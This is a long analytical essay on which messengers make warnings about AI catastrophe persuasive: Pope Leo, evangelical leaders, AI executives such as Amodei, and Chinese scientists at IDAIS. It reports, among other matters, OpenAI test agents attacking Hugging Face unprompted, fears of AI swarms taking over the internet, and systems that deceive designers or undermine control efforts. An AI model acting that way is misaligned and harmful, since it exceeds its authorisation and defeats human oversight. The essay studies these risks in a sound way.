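People who follow the papacy had good reason to expect Leo to speak about AI. Two days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution, and that AI was bringing another. He signed his encyclical on the anniversary of Leo XIII's letter on workers. In 2024, Francis had told G7 leaders that AI was both fascinating and frightening and that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

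A pope's general warning about technology is weak evidence of danger from AI, because he would very probably warn about harm to workers, the poor and the victims of war whether or not AI was about to escape human control. If a pope asked governments to prohibit superintelligence outright, that would be stronger evidence, since most Catholics would not have predicted it.

Leo may know a little more than his listeners do. He has spoken privately with people in the industry, and if they told him things they do not say in public, listeners can infer some of that information from his alarm. He resembles the president in Cukierman and Tommasi's model, who has read reports that voters have not. But Leo's listeners learn less from him than those voters learn from the president, because executives and researchers have been voicing similar fears in public.

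The pope's authority is better suited to moral questions than to factual ones, such as whether engineers can control a superintelligent system. Whether a few companies may expose everyone to a danger that most people never accepted is a moral question, and many people think popes are worth hearing on those. Leo seems to make the same distinction in a passage of the encyclical that 24 Chasa quotes, where he writes that on many concrete questions the Church does not claim to have the definitive opinion and encourages honest debate among experts.

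Letters from Leo reported that Marcus thought Pope Leo "by far the clearest thinker on AI among prominent world leaders". Marcus has long criticized the industry and agreed with much of the address, which makes the compliment less striking. Still, it suggests that a secular scientist can take a pope seriously on AI without sharing his faith, which would help Leo persuade people outside his Church.

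The American bishops, who set up a task force on AI in November 2026, may have more influence on Congress than the Vatican does. They have addressed a dangerous technology before, in their 1983 letter *The Challenge of Peace*, which criticized the nuclear arms race. The priest and sociologist Andrew Greeley later reported that the share of Catholics who thought the country spent too much on arms rose sharply within a year, while Protestants' views hardly changed. Protestants had seen the same news, so they serve as a comparison group, which the surveys on *Laudato si'* lacked. This is only one survey question, but it suggests that bishops can sometimes shift their own members' opinions on a technical matter of national security.

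### Evangelicals, who have no pope

Evangelicals have no pope, so their positions on AI come from denominations, advocacy groups and individual pastors. The public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, America's largest Protestant denomination, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in April 2019, long before most churches had thought about the subject. More than 60 evangelical leaders signed it.

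The evangelical leaders accepted military AI on condition that people oversee or review any lethal action, and denied that a commander could pass moral blame to a machine. Their position is milder than Leo's call for a ban on autonomous weapons. On work, they objected to measuring human worth by economic output, but also warned against using AI as an excuse for a life of pure leisure.

They expected AI to far surpass many human abilities, but wrote that they did not fear the future because nothing people create can thwart God's plan or supplant humanity. Taken literally, this gives readers a religious reason to believe that AI will never wipe out or permanently replace humanity. Four years later, the denomination adopted a resolution that asked government and industry to regulate and use AI with great care, and urged Christians to shape the technology before it shaped their churches.

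The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump about AI in May 2025. Moore had advised Trump's first presidential campaign on evangelical voters, and Rodriguez, who leads a national network of Hispanic churches, had prayed at his first inauguration. They wanted the United States to build powerful AI that cures diseases and solves practical problems, but not autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody can control. The Future of Life Institute draws almost the same distinction, which is more specific about control than Leo's call to disarm AI and much closer to the problem of superintelligence.

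Unlike Leo, Moore and Rodriguez had standing with Trump's religious supporters, and their argument let readers oppose superintelligence while still wanting to beat China. But they took little risk, because they praised Trump's leadership and wrote sixteen months before his "hoax" posts.

Russell Moore, who had no part in Johnnie Moore's campaign work and took a very different view of Trump, shows how a messenger can lose an audience. He led the Southern Baptists' policy arm when it published the 2019 statement. In 2021 he left the denomination after years of conflict over Trump, racism and the handling of sexual abuse, and he later edited the magazine Christianity Today. Evangelicals who admire him may take his warnings about technology as advice from a fellow believer, but though his theology has barely changed, those who think he deserted conservatives over Trump may regard him as an outsider.

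Some preachers connect AI with the biblical end of the world. Revelation 13 describes an image that is given breath and speaks, and a mark without which nobody can buy or sell. Teachers of biblical prophecy have long matched such verses to new inventions, and a talking machine that could also run a payment system fits them unusually well. The audience is large, since 39 percent of American adults and 63 percent of evangelical Protestants said in a 2022 Pew Research Center survey that humanity was living in the end times.

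Such preaching can make people afraid of AI without making them want a law against it. Believers who think God has foretold the catastrophe may doubt that a treaty could prevent it and think it more urgent to save souls. *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance to Addressing Global Climate Change* (David Barker and David Bearce, 2013) reports a similar pattern. Americans who believed in the Second Coming of Christ were about 12 points less likely to strongly support government action on climate change, after allowing for party, ideology and other differences. The study uses survey data, so some unmeasured difference between believers and others could explain part of the gap.

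Prophecy can also have the opposite effect. Christians who fear that a government or company will control all buying and selling have a strong reason to oppose concentrated power over AI, as Bannon does. Many would distrust an international regulator for the same reason, since prophecy teachers often describe the final tyranny as a world government. Leo's appeal for effective international institutions could therefore alarm listeners who agree with him that AI is dangerous.

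A pastor who wanted his congregation to support limits on AI might do better to talk about mass death, enslavement to machines or the arrogance of building a rival to humanity than about extinction. His listeners could share those concerns without believing that God would let humanity end early.

### Has anyone changed their mind?

No published survey appears to have compared Americans' views of AI before and after *Magnifica humanitas*, and no experiment has tested Leo's influence as Schuldt's tested Francis's. At least one test of messages about AI has used the pope's words without his name, which helps measure the effect of his argument but not the effect of knowing it came from him.

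Figures on attention are easier to find. Leo's post about machines being tools, not persons, got more than 1.7 million views and 33,000 likes within three days, according to Letters from Leo. But the post was about legal rights for AI, not catastrophe, and we can't tell from view counts whether anyone who saw it had disagreed beforehand.

The experience of 2015 gives some reason to expect division, but perhaps not at first. In May 2026, conservative Catholics could agree with Leo with little conflict with their politics. By October, after Trump's posts and technology investors' attacks on the pope, agreeing with him had become harder. If Li's explanation is right, the encyclical should have persuaded conservative Catholics more easily in its first three months than afterward.

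A pollster who asked a large sample about AI and religion before May 25, 2026 could still test Leo's influence by questioning the same people again, with Protestants as the comparison group, as Greeley did for the bishops' letter. To separate Leo's influence from that of Trump's posts, the pollster would also need to know which of the two each person had heard about.

A poll would not measure any effect on politicians. In August 2026 Leo told the International Catholic Legislators Network, at its annual meeting on human dignity and control of AI, that the subject was one of the defining questions of the age (Leo XIV, 2026, *To Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network*). A Catholic legislator who already worried about AI could now present a bill as an application of Church teaching, much as Republicans once cited Edwin Meese on prisons. That would not help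 much with a Southern Baptist colleague, who might need to hear the argument from Johnnie Moore.

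## Technology executives who warn about their own products

Warnings from executives at AI companies can seem very convincing because, unlike most clergy, these executives have an AI product to protect. A tobacco executive who told the public in 1955 that cigarettes cause cancer would have risked his company's sales, so people would have had good reason to believe him. Dario Amodei's calls for slower AI development look similar, but the comparison holds only if his warnings hurt Anthropic and he would have kept quiet if he thought the danger was small.

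### Amodei's plan

In September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had advanced drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's test agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally disobedient swarm could take over the entire internet.

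Anthropic's CEO wanted companies to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access. They would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Infobae objected that letting evaluators observe Anthropic would not slow it down, and that every part of the plan that would slow it depended on others.

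People who followed the industry would not have been surprised that Amodei was worried. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he had warned in January of a "real danger" of civilization-level damage. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reported that some people in Silicon Valley already saw him as a "doomer" who wanted to slow AI and shut out competitors, so they would have expected him to warn about it. A listener who had never heard of him would expect a chief executive to praise his product, and would be much more surprised. For people who knew his views, the news was that he wanted the whole industry to slow down, including his own company.

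### Rivals and employees who agreed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, wrote "Dario is right". He added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A model withheld from the public can still help build its successor, so Musk's version would do nothing about recursive self-improvement.

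On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software engineer's blog Tech Trenches, pointed out that they set no threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies had signed a milder request, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, as did Amodei. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, noted that the letter calls for preparations, not an immediate slowdown, and leaves out the full extent of the danger. That let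 people with very different fears sign it. A signature therefore shows that someone thinks the world may need a way to slow this research, not that they expect a catastrophe. Some signers added stronger comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies and countries had to slow the race together to survive.

A July 28 copy of the list of signatories in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 entries, some of them anonymous. Anthropic accounts for 533, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. Anthropic's staff had little to fear from signing, since their chief executive had signed too, and many of them joined the company because they cared about safety. OpenAI also backed the idea, but only for "some point in the future", according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Google told Bloomberg only that it was committed to developing AI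 safely (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). A Google employee's signature may therefore be more informative than an Anthropic employee's, but nobody outside the companies knows how many people considered the letter and declined to sign.

Almost a quarter of the signers, 267 people, withheld their names. Some probably expected trouble, which suggests that signing was risky for some people, but they avoided most of the risk by staying anonymous. Jacob Coxon, who signed by name, made a clearer sacrifice in September when he left what Nicastro called a lucrative job at Anthropic.

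### Why warn about a harmless product?

A company might warn that AI could escape human control even if that were very unlikely, because the warning advertises how powerful its product is. A model that might take over the internet could presumably also fix a customer's software. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay read partly as "a positioning statement", and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that some readers took his September essay for a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's public share sale. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion.

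Tech Trenches found that every such warning in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay. The blogger admits that he can't prove anyone planned this. A company that launches something or raises money nearly every month will almost always issue its warnings near one of these events, so the timing is weak evidence. But the advertising theory could be true even if nobody planned the timing. If warnings help sell a model, an executive would issue them whether or not engineers could control it. Listeners could then learn from a warning that the company thinks its model is powerful, but not whether the model is dangerous.

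Other critics think AI companies want rules that keep competitors out, which economists call regulatory capture. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules for leading laboratories let established companies write the law and shut out newcomers. If audits and evaluators cost a company $100 million a year, that would be about 0.1 percent of what Anthropic raised in November, but 10 percent of the budget of a challenger with $1 billion. Anthropic could want such a rule even if AI were safe, so its support would not be evidence of danger.

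In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws in November that fit this theory unevenly. Audits and embedded evaluators fit it well. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, which would most hurt the company whose newest model is best at research. Laboratories too far behind for the law to cover could catch up during the wait. A leader that only wanted to stay ahead would have little reason to ask for this rule, unless it was mainly worried about equally advanced rivals.

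Anthropic seems to have asked for less in private. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill, reported by Politico in October, that the company had been pitching to Congress. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Such weak rules fit poorly with Amodei's public alarm, but they also count against the capture theory, because they wouldn't keep competitors out. Anthropic seems more likely to have wanted one mild national law instead of several strict state ones. Six weeks later Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas.

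A warning could also help a company defend itself after a disaster, since its lawyers could say that it had told everyone and asked for rules. David Sacks's remark about liability suggests this motive. A cautious company might prepare such a defense even against a remote danger. But a public warning also proves that the company knew of the danger, which could help a victim's lawyer show that it had been reckless. Someone building a legal defense would also normally ask that companies obeying a new AI law be protected from lawsuits, but thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has written that they should not be.

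By the earlier arithmetic, even a 30 percent suspicion of one of these hidden motives removes most of a warning's value as evidence, though the warning may still be true. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the idea that Amodei is protecting his market position, and sees him as someone near the frontier who feels obliged to describe what is coming. She may be right, but Amodei would gain the same publicity whether or not he was sincere, so people who can't see his motives need to look at what his company has given up.

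### What Anthropic gave up

The table lists what Anthropic had done by the end of November 2026. The last column gives a reason the company might have had for each action even if it thought AI would never escape human control.

| Action | Who outside the company can check it? | Another reason to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Admit outside evaluators | The evaluators, within limits | Reassures customers and officials |
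| Delay training the next model by at least six weeks | Nobody directly | Protects a valuable model from theft |
| Pause general release of new frontier models | Customers | Avoids blame for misuse |
| Wait 14 days before a new model helps to improve future ones | Apparently nobody | Few |

Of the measures Anthropic has described in detail, the training delay set it back the most. The company moved the start from November to January and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. UA.News reported that dozens of engineers moved from improving the models to safety and security work, though smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than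 a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half its lead.

No outsider saw the original schedule, but Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month, according to Tech Trenches. Its author believes the schedule really did change, because lying in a prospectus carries legal risk. He also thinks the rise in the share price on the day of Amodei's November essay shows that investors did not see the delay as a drawback. But anyone who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay, and index funds had to buy the shares that same day, so the rise is very weak evidence of how investors viewed it.

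Even a real and expensive delay is only partly about loss of control. Anthropic said it wanted to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company that dismissed the idea of an AI takeover would still want to stop thieves from copying its most valuable asset. Similarly, the pause in releases is meant to last until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse by customers. The company had released two other models on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading.

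The 14-day wait is the action most closely tied to the fear of losing control, since it is meant to stop AI from improving itself too quickly for people to follow. It is also probably the least burdensome, lasting less than a quarter as long as the shortest wait Amodei wants Congress to require. If Anthropic waited the full 60 to 90 days while its rivals did not, that choice would be hard to explain except by real fear of an AI that builds its own successors.

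Still, the company's reluctance to go that far doesn't prove Amodei is insincere. He thinks someone else would build dangerous AI if Anthropic stopped, and the July letter describes the same pressure on every company and country. Under that pressure, a frightened executive and an unworried one might act almost the same way. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training while they investigated the summer's incidents, and that both were also said to be working on more powerful models. Such pauses are weak evidence of sincere worry, because most companies would want to be seen investigating.

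The evaluators may be the most useful of the four for a skeptic, although admitting them was a relatively small concession for Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. This supports the first of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down, and people can believe it without trusting him. However, thezvi judged that the companies had not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, and Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's finding is also about how fast AI is improving, not whether people will lose control of it.

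### Business leaders outside the laboratories

An investor or executive who doesn't sell AI models can't easily be accused of advertising them, but usually knows much less about them. At Berkshire Hathaway's annual meeting in 2024, Warren Buffett compared AI to nuclear weapons, describing both as genies that people had let out of the bottle. He also said he knew nothing about AI, and his main example of its dangers was fraud with faked videos. In 2025, the hedge fund manager Paul Tudor Jones told CNBC that AI developers at a private conference had taken seriously a 10 percent chance of AI killing half of humanity within 20 years. Jones had no model to promote, but he was passing on the developers' opinion, so his warning is only as reliable as theirs. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, and Richard Branson, who founded Virgin, signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

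Some executives depart from the industry's optimism about AI for reasons unrelated to human survival. In The Believe Journal's *Why AI Needs Faith*, a chip-industry veteran who now works at the Christian technology company Gloo complains that AI gives young people vague spirituality instead of Scripture. Twenty AI models averaged 48 out of 100 on the faith portion of a test by Gloo, which has an interest in the problem he describes.

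### Disliked and possibly right

Two days after Trump called the AI threat a hoax, the evangelical writer Russell Moore sided with AI executives on the facts. In *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, Moore (2026) asked why nobody cared that the heads of the most influential AI companies agreed their systems were almost beyond human control. The Christian broadcaster CBN News stated in the headline of *Gambling with Our Lives* (2026) that AI executives "all agree" the technology is developing dangerously fast.

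Moore has a point, because disliking executives is not by itself a reason to disbelieve their warnings. Someone who thinks they are greedy should expect them to call their products safe, and should find a warning more striking. Walster's readers likewise believed a criminal who argued for tougher courts. But this reasoning works only if the listener thinks the warning costs the company money. A listener who thinks fear helps sell AI or shut out competitors will attribute the warning to greed. This may be why executives' warnings failed with conservatives in focus groups.

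People who share these executives' fears don't necessarily trust them either. Tech Trenches reports that the Center for AI Safety brought together a coalition that publicly called Anthropic unsafe. According to Alberto, China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold the country back through "regulatory monopolies", which applies the capture theory to China instead of small start-ups.

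## Chinese scientists in the Western debate

Many American opponents of AI regulation suspect China of using safety to hold a rival back, which is also how the Global Times sees Amodei's proposal. They argue that the first country to build very powerful AI will gain an enormous military and economic advantage, and that Chinese companies will not slow down if American ones do. A slowdown, in their view, would put the same dangerous technology under Beijing's control. In April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent tweeted that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country "set the global standard", according to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

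A person can believe that AI might kill everyone and still accept this argument about China. Warnings from American senators, pastors and executives don't answer it, because they are about the technology. A Chinese scientist's warning of catastrophe is evidence about both the technology and China, but it is not equally strong evidence about each.

The value of a Chinese scientist's warning as evidence about AI depends on the scientist's expertise and very little on nationality. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have already given similar warnings, so it adds only one more expert opinion. The warning is also evidence about China, because it suggests that influential people there fear losing control of AI and might therefore accept limits. A government with that fear could still race if it feared an American victory more. But if Chinese leaders thought an uncontrollable system would destroy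 whoever built it, they would have a reason to hold back whatever the United States did.

### What the scientists have signed

Four Chinese names appear repeatedly in the Western debate. Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Ya-Qin Zhang is a former president of the search company Baidu. Zeng Yi is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University studies policy, not computer science, and advises China's cabinet, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

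In October 2023 Yao and Zhang convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Bengio and Stuart Russell. Chinese and Western scientists write joint statements at these meetings. The table draws on IDAIS's published signatory lists and, for London, on Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

| Meeting | Main demand | Chinese signatories include |
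|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action against uncontrolled AI development | Yao, Zhang, Zeng |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five "red lines" that no AI system should cross | Yao, Zhang, Xue, Zeng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, ByteDance's head of research |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between countries, safety guarantees, research on verification | Yao, Xue, Zeng, Zhipu's chief scientist |
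| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that outsiders can verify, systems designed to be safe | Yao, Zhang, Xue, a co-founder of StepFun |
| London, 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Yao, Zhang |

The Beijing statement is the most specific about loss of control. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". It says that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, unduly increase its own power, or consistently deceive its designers about its abilities. The other two red lines concern weapons of mass destruction and serious cyberattacks. The signatories wanted governments to register the largest training runs and developers to prove that their systems would not cross the red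 lines. The rule on self-improvement has a large gap, though, because a company could still use AI to build better AI if its engineers approved each step.

The scientists wrote in Shanghai that some existing systems already tend to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. The London declaration focused on misuse by people and treated loss of control as a future challenge. It predicted that within a year, people outside government with little technical skill would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. Rival governments may find it easier to agree on stopping terrorists, but the focus on misuse makes the declaration weaker evidence that its signatories fear superintelligence.

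None of these demands would ban superintelligence, but Yao and Zhang also signed the October 2025 call for a ban, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. Zeng later described the call as a statement that he, Xue and Max Tegmark had raised together. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists Peng Zhang, an AI company executive, among the signatories. Zhipu's chief executive has the same name, but the newsletter does not give the signatory's company.

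These scientists are familiar to people who follow AI safety. Zhang and Zeng had also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023. The scientists are unexpected as messengers mainly to Americans who have heard about China only as a competitor.

### A panel on Capitol Hill

On April 29, 2026, Bernie Sanders put Xue and Zeng in front of such an audience. They joined Tegmark and the AI researcher David Krueger by video for a 75-minute discussion livestreamed from the Capitol. Sanders quoted Yao's prediction that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people, and asked whether warnings like this were exaggerated.

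Zeng replied that nobody had scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophe, or a practical method for doing it. He thought people could lose control either by handing decisions to AI or by failing to notice when they needed to intervene. He also claimed that the work of the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing may rule out a provably safe AI. That goes too far, because their results show only that no single method can settle every such question. Engineers might still prove something about a particular system.

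Zeng was less pessimistic than the Americans who cite him might suggest. He disagreed with Krueger's picture of the future and hoped scientists could create a "super altruistic" AI.

Sanders instead asked Xue whether countries had responded effectively. Xue said their efforts were fragmented, and blamed uncertainty about the risks, the speed of the technology and international rivalry. He called the idea of a race between the United States and China an "inaccurate narrative" and proposed that the two countries cooperate on safety standards. A person could say all of this without expecting a catastrophe, so his remarks are weaker evidence than Zeng's that AI is dangerous.

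Sanders concluded that countries should cooperate as they had on nuclear weapons and pandemics. Tegmark attacked the race argument. He described a boy who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, and said it made no sense to legalize such harm "because China", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, went further that July. Its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Yao, Zeng and Xue alongside Chinese leaders as evidence that China wants to coordinate, and includes Zeng's 2023 warning to the United Nations Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. But listing these quotations together makes the case look stronger than it is, because the scientists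 who speak plainly about extinction can't commit China to anything, and the officials who could are much vaguer.

### What Beijing has said

The officials became somewhat less vague in July 2026, when Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must keep improving measures "to forestall loss of control". DigiChina's *Forum* calls this his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, but doubts that he meant the same thing as AI safety researchers. An essay published the day before in the Communist Party's leading theory journal suggested a broader idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgment and power. A government could pursue that aim by regulating chatbots, without limiting how capable AI becomes.

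In September, after Xi visited Washington, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. Neither government had agreed to negotiate over the kind of superintelligence that Yao and Zhang wanted to prohibit.

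Bessent defended the dialogue that November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He may still have wanted the United States to set the standard, but he now accepted that the two countries had safety matters to discuss.

Nothing suggests that the Chinese scientists persuaded him. The July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face gave both governments an obvious reason to talk. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would probably be one trigger for a notification. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that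 relations between the two countries would allow.

### Independent scholars or government voices?

American critics discount the scientists either because they don't speak for the Chinese government or because they do. If Yao, for example, is an independent scholar, his warning is honest evidence about AI but weak evidence of what Beijing would accept. If he is repeating a government message, the warning is weaker evidence about AI and stronger evidence of what Beijing is willing to have said in its name. The Dossier's *Bernie's Beijing Panel and the Horseshoe AI Doomers* calls Xue and Zeng "state-aligned figures" to discredit them, but their ties to the state are also why they are relevant to the race argument.

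These scientists seem to be somewhere between independent scholars and government spokespeople. Xue chairs a national expert committee on AI governance, and he, Yao and Zeng help lead China's AI safety institute. The Carnegie Endowment traces the institute to years of effort by people like them, beginning with a small group of worried scientists in the late 2010s. That looks more like scholars persuading officials than repeating an official line.

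The objection that their warnings are weak evidence of China's willingness to accept limits is harder to answer. China would benefit if the United States slowed down alone, so Beijing might allow warnings about AI whether or not it would accept limits itself. As an invented example, suppose an American thinks there is a 30 percent chance that China would accept binding limits, and that prominent Chinese scientists would warn publicly with probability 0.9 if it would and 0.7 if it would not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3, so their warnings should raise the American's estimate only to 36 percent.

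Under the same assumptions, silence from these scientists would have been more informative than their warnings, lowering the estimate from 30 percent to about 13. Their statements are therefore evidence against the claim that nobody in China is allowed to raise the subject, but they don't show that China would stop.

Some evidence suggests that diplomacy plays a part. I-AIIG, Xue's institute at Tsinghua, publicized his appearance in *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), which it probably would not have done if officials had disapproved. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, another Tsinghua commentary, Dong calls the pairing of safety and prosperity China's "distinctive contribution" to the debate. Yao has promoted Shanghai as a potential world center for AI safety governance, according to Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global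 Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*.

But the scientists also give their warnings inside China, where slowing American companies can't be the aim. After the Beijing dialogue, they took the red lines to senior Chinese officials and to chief executives. Zheng Nanning, an expert who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned three months later that AI could escape control by improving itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The Beijing statement also calls for letting countries sell AI abroad only if an international audit finds their safety rules adequate, which Chinese exporters might dislike.

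### What Chinese companies and regulators do

Signatures from Zhipu, ByteDance and StepFun show that some people in Chinese industry are concerned about AI risk, but not that any of these companies would slow down. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and their companies went on building more powerful models.

Xue told Sanders that China regulates AI in layers, with general laws on data, quickly written rules for new products and voluntary commitments by companies. He said the government avoids heavy punishment unless the public interest is clearly in danger. Zeng mentioned a rule from ten ministries that restricts how chatbots that imitate people interact with children. These measures show that Beijing can impose rules on its AI companies, a fact missing from some versions of the race argument. But the measures mostly concern content, privacy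 and children, and a government could enforce all of them while trying to build superintelligence first.

Chinese laboratories provide more direct evidence of interest in catastrophic risks. Zeng's institute has published a test covering 94 classes of AI safety threat. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, released a framework for managing severe risks, including loss of control. It sets thresholds that developers should not cross. Such work is a small sacrifice compared with delaying a leading model.

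A delay like that would be much stronger evidence. Suppose the probability that Chinese regulators would hold back a leading Chinese model for fear of losing control of it is 0.3 if China is willing to accept limits and 0.03 if it is not. If they did hold one back for that reason, the same American's estimate should rise from 30 to 81 percent.

### A foreign messenger with the wrong host

Many Americans may never weigh this evidence. Fox News wrote that Sanders was "cozying up" to Chinese officials and described Tsinghua as funded by the Communist Party. Stoll made similar accusations in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*. The Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. According to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), Sanders answered that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading scientists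 from the two countries could talk too.

Xue and Zeng are about as far from in-group messengers for American conservatives as speakers can be, and Sanders was unlikely to reassure those viewers as host. A Republican might have done better. In April 2026 Senator Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, was preparing to lead a bipartisan delegation to Shanghai and Beijing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, written by Americans who had just returned from the same cities, reports that Chinese experts shared their concern about losing control of AI. Americans who distrust Zeng might believe a compatriot who had questioned him. Republican voters may also feel differently about an agreement with China than about Chinese professors.

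In the Arctic experiment, Americans trusted a dovish Russian president more than a hawkish one. This suggests that Yao's long record of warnings may help him with Americans, even though it makes him a less surprising messenger. They might find a Chinese general who suddenly called for a halt less convincing, although more surprising.

McGuire thinks the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If the American lead disappears, appeals from Chinese scientists may become less persuasive, just as few participants wanted to reciprocate when Russia was stronger. But the comparison is loose, because signing a statement is not a visible action by a head of state, as closing a base is.

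### The Pugwash precedent

Scientists from rival powers faced the same suspicions during the Cold War. In 1957 a group that included American and Soviet scientists met in Pugwash, Canada, to discuss the danger of nuclear weapons, and further conferences followed for decades. The Soviet participants needed their government's permission to attend. In 1961 the staff of a U.S. Senate subcommittee on internal security published a report that treated the meetings as an opportunity for Soviet propaganda.

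Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS with Pugwash and connects the earlier conferences with several arms treaties, including the 1972 treaty limiting missile defense. That treaty shows how state-approved scientists can matter. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the American argument that missile defenses would drive both sides to build more missiles. Soviet scientists heard that argument at Pugwash and similar meetings and took it home, and in 1972 their government signed the treaty. It may have signed for other reasons, since missile defense was expensive and the Americans had begun building their own. But if the scientists did help, it was by persuading their own government, and the American public's opinion of them hardly mattered.

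IDAIS may be more useful for the same reason. The organizers say that Chinese officials responded enthusiastically to the red lines, and such meetings could influence Beijing even if no American changed his mind. An agreement on AI would be harder to check than the missile treaty, because satellites could photograph missile defense sites but can't show what a data center is computing. Pugwash participants also met in private, so they could try out ideas that their governments had not yet approved, which Xue and Zeng could hardly do on a livestream from the Capitol.

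## What tests of messengers on AI risk show

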